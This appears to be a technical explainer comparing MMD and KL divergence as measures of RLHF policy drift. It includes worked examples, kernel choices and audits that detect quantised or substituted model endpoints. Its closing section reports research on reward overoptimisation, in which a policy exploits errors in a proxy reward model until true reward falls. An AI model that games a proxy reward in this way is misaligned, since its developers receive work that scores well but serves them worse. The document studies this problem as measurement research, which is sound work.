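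The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. Apart from a scaling factor, its value for a response is that response's average similarity to the policy's responses minus its average similarity to the reference's. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, describe it as a weighted sum of kernel evaluations, which can be computed from two samples. Sorting the responses by this value shows what has changed, with those most typical of the policy at one end and those most typical of the reference at the other.

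In the toy example, the unscaled witness function is 0.62 for "Yes!", −0.02 for "Yes.", 0.02 for "No!" and −0.62 for "No.". The small positive value for "No!" is misleading, because the policy writes that response less often than the reference does (2% against 5%). The value is positive because the policy uses more exclamation marks overall and the kernel treats each position separately. With a kernel that returns 1 for identical responses and 0 for all others, the witness function is the difference between the two probabilities, which is −0.03 for "No!".

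### An estimate from three responses a side

With $n$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the policy and $m$ responses $z_1,\dots,z_m$ from the reference, the usual unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i,z_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,z_j).$$

*Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes it as the unbiased estimate with the least variance. *Distribution free tests for model selection based on maximum mean discrepancy* (Brück, Fermanian and Min, 2024) uses a variant for equal sample sizes that also drops the cross pairs with $i = j$, so its value can depend on the order of the responses.

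Suppose the policy generates "Yes!", "Yes!" and "Yes.", and the reference generates "Yes.", "No." and "No.". The three pairs within the policy's sample match at 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 4/3. The pairs within the reference's sample also average 4/3. Nine cross pairs combine a policy response with a reference response. Each "Yes!" matches the three reference responses at 1, 0 and 0 positions, and the policy's "Yes." matches them at 2, 1 and 1, so the cross pairs have 6 matches in total, an average of 2/3. The estimate is $4/3 + 4/3 - 2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$.

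The true value is 0.385, so three responses give a poor estimate. Another draw might be "Yes!", "Yes." and "No." from the policy and "Yes.", "Yes." and "No." from the reference, which gives −0.44. An unbiased estimate of a small positive quantity must sometimes be negative. Some researchers keep the pairs that match a response with itself and divide by $n^2$ and $m^2$. This version is never negative, but its average is too high, especially in small samples.

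The computing time for maximum mean discrepancy grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing 1,000 responses with another 1,000 takes about two million kernel evaluations. Gretton and colleagues also offer approximations whose computing time grows only in proportion to the sample size.

### Telling a difference from chance

A permutation test can be used to assess whether two identical models could have produced the estimate of 1.33. It pools the six responses, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and computes the estimate for each split. If the models are identical, the labels "policy" and "reference" are arbitrary, and the actual split should be no more likely than any other to give a high estimate. Of the 20 possible splits, four give 1.33, eight give 0.22 and eight give −0.89. The p-value is the share of splits with an estimate at least as high as the observed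 one, which here is 4 in 20, or 20%.

The test therefore does not reject equality at the usual 5% level, even though no split gives a higher estimate. It can never reject equality with three responses in each group, because swapping the groups leaves the estimate unchanged, so the p-value is at least 2 in 20, or 10%. Larger samples have too many splits to try them all, so the test uses a random selection.

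With enough responses, the test will detect even a trivial difference, so a low p-value does not mean that the difference is large. To judge its size, we can compare it with the MMD between two samples from the reference. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, with human writing as the reference. They turned each text into 67 counts of grammatical features and compared texts from seven open models with human texts of five kinds, including news reports and spoken conversation. They also repeatedly drew two separate samples from the human texts and measured the MMD between them. The upper end of that range shows how large an MMD sampling noise alone tends to produce. All seven models differed from the human baseline in every setup, and which model came closest depended on the kind of text and not on the model's size.

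To measure drift, one would compare two samples from the reference policy in the same way, each with as many responses as in the main comparison. Sample size particularly affects the estimate that keeps self-pairs, which Nieth and colleagues use. In the toy example, comparing the reference with itself gives an average estimate of 0.45 with three responses per sample and 0.014 with 100, although the true value is zero.

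### When zero means identical

Suppose one model writes "Yes!" half the time and "No." half the time, while another writes "Yes." half the time and "No!" half the time. They have no response in common, but each token appears at each position as often in one model's responses as in the other's, so the position-counting kernel gives an MMD of zero.

A characteristic kernel rules this out: its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The exact-match kernel is characteristic for responses of limited length, because its average features are simply the probabilities of all possible responses. For lists of numbers such as embeddings, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

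$$k(u,v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives as an example of a characteristic kernel, along with the Laplacian. When $u$ and $v$ are embeddings of texts, the guarantee covers only the embeddings, not whatever they leave out of the texts.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. For two embeddings at distance 1, the kernel is practically zero at $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.61 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.995 at $\sigma = 10$. A very small bandwidth makes the kernel behave like exact match, because only near-identical embeddings count as similar. When $\sigma$ is very large, MMD is roughly the distance between the two sets' average embeddings divided by $\sigma$, and differences in spread or shape barely affect it.

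The usual compromise, the median heuristic, sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs in the pooled data. Nieth and colleagues computed it once for each kind of text, from the full set of human texts, because MMD values from different bandwidths are not comparable. The bandwidth should also stay fixed when tracking drift through training. If it were recalculated at every checkpoint, it would grow as the policy's embeddings moved away from the reference's, hiding part of the movement. Developers can also tune the kernel to make a difference easier to detect, but Kübler and colleagues explain that the test is then usually run on separate data to avoid overfitting.

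### Kernels for text

The table below compares the sentence "the answer is yes" with two others under different kernels, counting each word as a token.

| Kernel | With "the answer is no" | With "so the answer is yes" | Characteristic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| All substrings (shared runs of tokens) | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Position by position (Hamming) | 3 | 0 | No |
| Gaussian on embeddings | Depends on the embedding | Depends on the embedding | For embeddings only |

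The all-substrings kernel counts how often each run of tokens occurs in each text, multiplies the two counts, and adds up the products over all runs. It still detects overlap when an extra word shifts the tokens after it, but it is slow to compute. The Hamming kernel is fast, but a single word added at the start can remove every match. Of the four kernels, only an embedding kernel can treat a paraphrase as similar when it shares no words with the original.

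A linear kernel on embeddings, $k(u,v) = u \cdot v$, needs no bandwidth. Its feature map leaves the embedding unchanged, so MMD is the distance between two average embeddings. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this quantity without calling it MMD. The paper averages a model's hidden states, the activations inside its network, over the prompts of a benchmark, and measures how far this average, or centroid, moves during supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The paper's own method penalises changes to the dominant directions of each weight matrix. In most comparisons, the centroid moved less under this method than under ordinary fine-tuning.

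The hidden-state distance does not measure drift in responses. Each model computes its own hidden states from the prompts. A network could rotate the activations in one layer and undo the rotation in the next, which would move the centroid without changing any response.

The paper's results also show no simple link between this distance and lost ability. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a method called dynamic fine-tuning often moved the centroid furthest, but it kept a higher average score outside mathematics than the paper's own method (43.8% against 42.8%). However, it solved a smaller share of problems at least once in four attempts (61.3% against 66.1%).

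### *Model Equality Testing*

Many companies let customers query an open model such as Meta's Llama over the internet. To save money, a company may quantise the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, and customers have no direct way to tell. Gao, Liang and Guestrin asked whether a customer could detect this by comparing only the text of the company's responses with text generated from the published weights.

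Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each a random 100-character string from Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. They drew 250 completions from each side, an average of 10 per prompt. The kernel was zero for any two completions of different prompts, so the test did not lose information as pooling does. They drew both samples from the reference 1,000 times to see how high the estimate gets by chance. A permutation test gave similar results.

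A test's power is the share of trials in which it correctly detects a difference. The Hamming kernel did best, with a median power of 77.4% across quantised and watermarked versions of five models (a watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own output). Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit quantisation in every trial with Llama-3 70B, but in only 8% of trials with Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms.

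The exact-match kernel is characteristic, but that property helps little in a small sample. On Wikipedia prompts, the kernel detected 4-bit quantisation in 5% of trials, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel, because long completions almost never repeat. It reached 77% on coding prompts, where repeats are presumably more common. A kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, also did much worse than Hamming. This may be because its formula, $\exp(-\text{distance})$, gives texts 20 edits apart a similarity of about two in a billion, so it behaves almost like exact match, as a kernel does when its bandwidth is too small.

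The Hamming test was weak at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision 32-bit weights. With more samples, other tests reached full power on this comparison, but the Hamming test improved only slowly, which suggests that its kernel misses much of the difference. The change may still matter to users. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3.1 8B averaged 67% correct at full precision and 39% at 16 bits. These scores aren't directly comparable with the detection rates, which come from Wikipedia prompts, but they are a reason not to treat a failure to detect a difference as proof that quality hasn't dropped.

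Fine-tuning was easier to detect. When Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, the test already had more than 50% power after one pass through the data, or 42 optimisation steps. This held even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A policy in RLHF usually trains for much longer, so a test of this kind would probably detect movement very early, well before anyone could say whether the movement was harmful.

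Because the statistic estimates a distance, it can also rank models. The paper measured squared MMD between every pair of 13 models, comparing characters instead of tokens because the models tokenise text differently. Models from the same family mostly clustered together regardless of size, which the paper interprets as a sign that training data matters more than scale. The test always distinguished models from different families, but its power within the Llama family ranged from 53% to 100%.

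An audit in the summer of 2024 covered 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by a particular company) from nine companies. It flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights, and 11 of the 31 did. Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B had a squared MMD of about 0.03 from the published model, roughly the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance from that model. One author co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses. The results may no longer hold, because companies change these services often, and one of the nine withdrew its endpoints during the study.

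The paper also checked whether MMD was related to quality. On the coding problems, squared MMD accounted for 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap between versions of a model. MMD did not show which version was better, and some endpoints with a nonzero MMD from the published model scored higher than it did. MMD was also a poor guide to the accuracy gap when both versions failed. Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B wrote incorrect code and the 4-bit version wrote nonsense, so the MMD was high although both scored close to zero. The paper compared ways of serving a model rather than stages of training against a reward, so these results don't establish how MMD and gold reward change together under optimisation.

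### Comparing tool choices instead of text

Later audits have moved away from comparing raw text with the Hamming kernel. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one successor, RUT, which ranks responses using the reference model's probabilities. Its reported power was higher against the substitutions it was tested on. The paper also cites a survey of companies that resell access to leading models, in which 11 of the 24 endpoints checked failed an identity test. At least one service sold as GPT-5 was running the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

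Wang and colleagues object that text is a fragile basis for such tests because providers often add a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's message), which changes the wording of responses without changing the model. Their test, AgentProv, looks at which tool a model picks when it acts as an agent. Each of 20 templates makes a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several equally suitable tools. The test randomises the order of the tools and matches the length of their descriptions, then samples 50 choices per template.

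The kernel is exact match on the template and the chosen tool. Each template typically has only four to six possible outcomes, so repeats are common and exact match works well. Squared MMD is then the sum of squared differences between the two models' choice frequencies, with a scaling factor. The permutation test shuffles the labels 1,000 times within each template.

AgentProv, *Model Equality Testing* and RUT each told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models. When the researchers added system prompts to an unchanged model, AgentProv reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 53% for RUT and 67% for *Model Equality Testing*. These reports are false alarms only if the test is meant to identify which weights are running. The system prompts changed the distribution of responses, and a test that compares responses should detect that.

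Anyone using MMD to measure a policy's drift has to give the policy and the reference the same system prompt and sampling settings. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that their test detected a difference in every trial when they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 1 to 0.5 without changing the weights.

A model's tool choices also seem to reflect its origin. In seven of the eight families with several members, the average squared MMD was 1.8 to 3 times larger between families than within them. The exception was Hermes, whose developers applied one fine-tuning recipe to three different base models. Each Hermes model stayed closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models, so by this measure the shared fine-tuning changed them less than their base models already differed from one another.

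## What does each measure detect that the other misses?

KL divergence depends on the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each response, so it is sensitive to a response that was almost impossible and is now rare. Such a response barely changes MMD, which depends on the difference between the probabilities. MMD's kernel lets opposite differences on similar responses cancel, so MMD can be lower for a change of wording than for a change of subject. KL can't make this distinction because it doesn't account for similarity between responses.

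### Swapping similar and dissimilar words

In this invented example, a model labels a picture with one word. Policy A exchanges the probabilities that the reference gives to "cat" and "kitten", and policy B exchanges those it gives to "cat" and "table".

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "kitten" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
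| Probability of "table" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| MMD, exact-match kernel | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| MMD, similarity kernel | 0 | 0.38 | 1.14 |

For both policies, the KL divergence is $0.90\ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.90) \approx 2.46$ nats. The formula uses only the probabilities, so it makes no difference which word gained probability.

The similarity kernel assigns 1 to identical words, 0.9 to "cat" and "kitten", and 0.1 to every other pair. Compared with the reference, policy A moves 0.85 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten", so the squared MMD is $0.85^2 \times (1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9) \approx 0.145$ and the MMD is 0.38. Policy B moves the same amount from "cat" to "table", which have a similarity of 0.1, so its MMD is 1.14. Under the exact-match kernel, "kitten" and "table" are equally unlike "cat", so MMD doesn't distinguish the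 policies either.

In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) use a similar cat-and-kitten illustration to argue for a Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for similarity between words. Their picture shows a small cat, so "kitten" is a good answer. If the picture showed an adult cat, policy A would be wrong 95% of the time, and the similarity kernel would discount most of that error.

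### A rare response becomes more common

In a second invented example, the reference gives one particular response with probability one in a million, and the policy gives it with probability 0.01. All other responses keep their relative frequencies. The KL divergence is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}.$$

The policy has moved about 0.01 of its probability from ordinary responses to the rare one, so its average features move by about 0.01 times the distance between the rare response's features and the average features of the others. With a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, that distance is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so MMD is at most 0.014. If the reference had given the rare response a probability of one in a billion, this limit would barely change, but KL would rise to 0.15 nats.

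An MMD of 0.014 is hard to detect with 1,000 responses from each model. Gretton and colleagues prove that when the two models are identical, the estimate that includes each response's comparison with itself can average as much as $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$. Their distribution-free test rejects equality at the 5% level only when this estimate exceeds about 0.15.

Those are worst-case figures, and the unbiased estimate removes the upward bias, but it is still noisy. Suppose the similarity between two ordinary responses typically varies by 0.1, after allowing for each response's average similarity to the others. Gretton and colleagues' variance formula implies that the estimated squared MMD between identical models has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, which is larger than the 0.0002 that the rare response can add at most.

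An exact-match kernel may do better here. If ordinary responses never repeat, about ten of the policy's 1,000 responses will be the same text, and the reference's sample will almost certainly contain no copies of it. A permutation test would put all ten copies in one group in only about 0.2% of shuffles, so it would reject equality. But the kernel detects only exact repeats, so it would miss the same bad advice worded in ten different ways.

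Developers with access to probabilities can find the change easily. Each of those ten responses has a log-ratio of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, while the other 990 have log-ratios of −0.01. Developers could still miss the change if they checked only the average, because 0.082 nats seems negligible beside the several nats that training often produces. They would have to look at individual log-ratios. They would also have to sample from the policy, because 1,000 responses from the reference have only a 0.1% chance of including the rare one.

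MMD is insensitive here because it measures absolute changes in probability rather than changes relative to the reference's probability. For an exact-match kernel, squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability. Gretton and colleagues contrast this with Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which divides each squared difference by the reference's probability. In this example, that division turns 0.0001 into 100, roughly the chi-squared divergence. How much such a response can harm true reward depends on how extreme the errors in the proxy reward can be.

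### Small KL forces small MMD

The two measures are linked through the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y |\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)|.$$

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. In the cat example it is 0.85 for both policies.

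Suppose the kernel is bounded by 1, so that $k(y,y) \le 1$ and every feature list $\phi(y)$ has length at most 1. MMD is the length of the difference between the average features, and the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \Big\| \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\,\phi(y) \Big\| \le \sum_y |\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)|\,\|\phi(y)\| \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

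*Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves the corresponding bound for any bounded kernel, with a total variation that omits the factor of one half. The second step is Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) uses to bound another distance in the same way. Together they give

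$$\mathrm{MMD} \le 2\,\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first inequality also follows from the definition of MMD. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes both total variation and MMD as the largest gap between two models' averages of a function, with the function chosen from a different class for each measure. Twice the total variation is the largest gap over all functions with values between −1 and 1. MMD is the largest gap over functions $w \cdot \phi(y)$ with $\|w\| \le 1$. With this kernel, these functions also stay between −1 and 1, so they all belong to the first class and MMD can't exceed twice the total variation.

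The bound holds for each prompt, so the average squared MMD is at most twice the average KL. For example, an average KL of 0.005 nats limits the root-mean-square MMD to 0.1 for any kernel bounded by 1.

But MMD with such a kernel cannot exceed 2, so the inequality is uninformative once KL reaches 2 nats. The film-review policy that Amini and colleagues measured had a KL of 6.76 nats. The guarantee is therefore useful early in training or under a strong penalty.

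### Small MMD does not force small KL

*Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* gives a counterexample that also applies to responses. If the reference always gives the same response and the policy gives a different one with probability $1/n$, KL is infinite for every $n$, because the reference never gives the second response. With a kernel between 0 and 1, MMD is at most $\sqrt{2}/n$, or 0.0014 for $n = 1000$.

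A language model usually gives every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but the probability of a long response can be very close to zero. Suppose a policy writes one particular string of 200 nonsense tokens 1% of the time, and the reference gives each of those tokens a probability of $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000. The log-ratio for that response is about 1,995, so the KL divergence is about 20 nats, but MMD is at most 0.014.

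MMD can also be tiny when the two models have no responses in common. Suppose each model chooses uniformly among a million responses, none of which the other can produce. The total variation is then 1, its maximum, and KL is infinite, but MMD with the exact-match kernel is only $\sqrt{2/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0014$. Because that kernel is characteristic, MMD is above zero whenever the two distributions differ, but it can still be this small.

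The 2009 paper proves that, for many kernels, two different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD. Its example uses numbers instead of texts. It starts with a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 and adds a regular ripple, so that the probability density rises 50% above the uniform level and falls 50% below it. As the ripples get finer, MMD falls towards zero, because a smooth kernel barely distinguishes a peak from the trough next to it. KL stays at 0.065 nats for any whole number of ripples. The cat-and-kitten swap is a crude version of this, since it moves probability only a short distance as measured by the kernel.

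A low MMD may reflect the kernel's bandwidth as much as the similarity between the models. According to the paper, a Gaussian kernel's MMD approaches zero for any two distributions with smooth densities as the bandwidth becomes very small or very large.

### What each measure requires

| | KL divergence | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Both models' probabilities for the same responses | Responses from both models |
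| Different tokenisers | Token-by-token comparison fails, so each model must score whole texts | Can compare characters or embeddings |
| Responses per prompt | One from the policy is enough | At least two from each model for an unbiased per-prompt estimate |
| Unit | Nats | Depends on the kernel |
| Upper limit | None | $\sqrt{2}$ for a kernel between 0 and 1 |
| Details to report with it | Direction; per token or per response | Kernel, embedding, bandwidth and sample size |

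Developers have the probabilities during training, but outsiders often don't. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the reference's weights are public, an auditor can compute its probabilities locally and needs only the policy's from the endpoint.

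The same paper shows how much a test can gain from log-probabilities. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. Their test sends the prompt "x" ten times to each of two models and asks for one token each time. It averages the log-probability of each likely token and compares the two models' averages. The test draws on the same information as KL divergence but does not calculate it. The researchers compared their test with the Hamming-kernel MMD test from *Model Equality Testing*, which they ran on 25 prompts with ten completions each.

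A test's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher value to a changed model than to an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing). The log-probability test had an AUC of 0.915 and the MMD test 0.670. When weights were removed from the model, the log-probability test reached an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in a thousand gone, while the MMD test reached it only with half of them gone. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $146 with MMD. More completions would have made the MMD test more powerful, but also more expensive. Because the comparison covers only the detection of a change, it doesn't show which statistic better measures the size of a change.

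Log-probabilities can miss changes that users would notice. Chauvin and colleagues define them at temperature 1, before the sampling settings take effect, so a company that lowered the temperature would change its responses without changing these values. An MMD test uses the responses, so it can detect such a change. A KL divergence calculated from unadjusted log-probabilities reflects the model's weights and prompt, and may not describe the text people receive.

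MMD can compare texts from models with different tokenisers. This is useful when comparing unrelated models but rarely matters in RLHF, where the policy and the reference normally share a tokeniser. *Model Equality Testing* handled different tokenisers by comparing characters, but this made its MMD test worse at detecting quantisation and watermarks.

### Paraphrase, length and diversity

KL counts every change of wording, however trivial. If the reference chooses "big" over "large" 5% of the time and the policy always chooses "big", each such choice adds $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, and ten in a response add 30 nats. MMD with an embedding kernel would probably be very small for the same change, but the Hamming kernel would register it, so whether MMD tolerates paraphrase depends on the kernel.

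The measures also respond differently to length. In the earlier example, where a policy's average response doubled from 100 to 200 tokens, the extra length alone added 0.31 nats to the KL divergence. The Hamming kernel pads short responses with a special token up to a fixed limit and counts matching padding as agreement. Suppose the limit is 50 tokens, the reference always writes 10, the policy always writes 40, and no two responses share any words. Two reference responses match at 40 padded positions, two policy responses at 10, and a mixed pair at 10. Dividing these counts by 50 keeps the kernel between 0 and 1 and gives a squared MMD of $0.8 + 0.2 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The MMD is therefore 0.77, all of it due to length. An embedding kernel might barely detect the same change if the longer answers covered the same subject.

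Both measures detect a loss of diversity, but MMD detects it only to the extent that the kernel distinguishes the lost outputs from those that remain. In the earlier example of a policy that keeps only one of the reference's two proofs, KL is 0.69 nats. MMD is 0.67 if the kernel gives the two proofs a similarity of 0.1, but only 0.22 if the similarity is 0.9. If the reference had instead produced only one proof and the policy both, MMD would be the same but KL would be infinite.

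The three averages that make up squared MMD contain more information than the total. When the similarity between the proofs is 0.1, the average similarity is 0.55 among the reference's responses and 1 among the policy's. A rise like this shows that the policy's responses have become less varied, which neither the total MMD nor the KL divergence shows by itself.

Some losses of diversity are undetectable from any sample of practical size. Gretton and colleagues describe a construction that applies well to language models, in which the policy chooses evenly from a fixed set of a million responses drawn from the reference. In 1,000 draws from this policy, the chance that no response repeats is about 61% (the paper gives 63%). A sample with no repeats could equally well have come from the reference, so no test of the texts can tell the models apart. The difference is obvious from the probabilities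 the models assign. If the reference gives a typical response a probability of $e^{-100}$ and the policy gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is about 86 nats for every response.

### Does MMD measure meaning?

Na and colleagues call their distance "semantic-aware" because it accounts for relationships between tokens. The term could also describe an MMD computed on embeddings, but such an MMD can't detect differences that the embedding leaves out. For example, if a correct and an incorrect answer have the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change the MMD.

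Real embeddings usually separate the two answers, but often not by much. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether language models recognise particular people, and compared each model's answer with a correct biography. The average embedding similarity to the correct text was 0.88 for answers that a judge accepted as showing recognition and 0.80 for answers that failed, excluding refusals. The two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them, because an invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one from the same field.

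MMD can still detect a change despite this overlap, because it compares averages and doesn't have to classify each response. Suppose the reference's answers to a question had an average similarity of 0.88 to the correct biography, the policy's answers averaged 0.80, and the kernel was this similarity. MMD would then be at least 0.08, since similarity to the correct biography is one of the functions whose gap it maximises. Enough samples would reveal this difference. But a harmless change of style could easily produce the same value or a larger one, so developers couldn't tell from the value that the policy had begun inventing facts.

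Embedding similarity did worse in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026). Its AUC for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, was 0.41, worse than guessing. Word overlap scored 0.42, while a classifier that used the model's internal states reached 0.86. So a kernel that compares words instead of embeddings may also be poor at detecting hallucinations.

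*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found that the performance of an embedding-based detector depends on the kind of error. The detector wrongly flagged none of the faithful answers in the NQ dataset, but all of them in HaluEval, where ChatGPT had produced the hallucinations. The paper attributes the difference to errors that keep the topic and style of a faithful answer, and argues that RLHF makes such errors more common. If so, an embedding kernel would become less sensitive to factual errors as the policy became more fluent. The evidence for that trend is weak, because the datasets differ in more than the training of the models behind them.

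KL doesn't measure accuracy either. It detects a shift between right and wrong answers, but not whether the shift is an improvement. On a yes-or-no question, KL is 1.76 nats whether accuracy falls from 90% in the reference to 10% in the policy or rises from 10% to 90%.

MMD can measure a difference in accuracy if the kernel has a feature for correctness. *Model Equality Testing* describes a kernel whose only feature is whether a response passes an automatic check. MMD is then the absolute difference between the two models' pass rates, so a fall from 90% to 70% gives an MMD of 0.20. This kernel ignores every other change in the responses, and it requires a reliable checker. Developers with such a checker could report the two pass rates instead, which would also show which model was better.

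## How does true reward change as KL divergence grows?

As the KL divergence from the reference grows, a policy trained against a proxy usually sees its gold reward rise quickly, level off, and then fall. Theory explains the rise and the levelling-off fairly well, but the fall depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues gave the first formulas for this curve. They started from GPT-3 models trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions, and most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes many small updates. Most runs had no KL penalty, because adding one had not raised the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

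They wrote the formulas in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gain in gold reward over the starting policy is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods and between reward models. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, the $\alpha$ term is the gain from optimising and the $\beta$ term is the loss that eventually overtakes it.

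Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted best, rather than by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula had no such test, and it can't be right near the start of training, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes that slope finite but gave worse predictions at large distances.

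Both curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on single prompts change much less smoothly. For the paper's riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picks "A sponge" from 10 draws, which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it picks an answer about a tornado, and the gold score drops to −0.34. With 30,000 it picks an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scores at 0.55, above the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too.

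### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

A caption in the paper calls $\alpha/(2\beta)$ the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at

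$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-n and $\alpha = 0.6$ for reinforcement learning, with $\beta = 0.25$ for both. These values are invented, but they give curves of the right general shape.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.85 |
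| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.01 (close to the peak) |

Gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws. The entire gain is lost by 16 nats, but no one would get that far in practice because it would take about 24 million draws. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at $d = e^{1.4} \approx 4.06$, or 16.4 nats, at almost the same value as the best-of-n peak.

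The exponential makes the reinforcement-learning peak hard to predict. If $\beta$ were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 to 6.25 nats, but the reinforcement-learning peak would move from 16 to 55 nats. A modest error in a fitted coefficient could therefore lead developers to stop training far too early or far too late.

### Reward models, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use one value of $\alpha$ for every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. By the formula above, a smaller $\beta$ gives a later and higher peak.

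Gold reward also improved with more preference data above about 2,000 comparisons, though the coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend as they did with proxy size. With fewer comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons reduced validation loss more than repeating the same ones. Guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same comparisons, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

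The size of the policy mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same. The larger policy showed no sign of exploiting the proxy sooner, though the experiment compared only two sizes.

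### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also began to fall at a much larger KL. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of $n$, because every response still comes from the reference. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the previous policy. If $d$ grows at a steady rate, KL grows with the square of the number of steps, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues observed without a penalty. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

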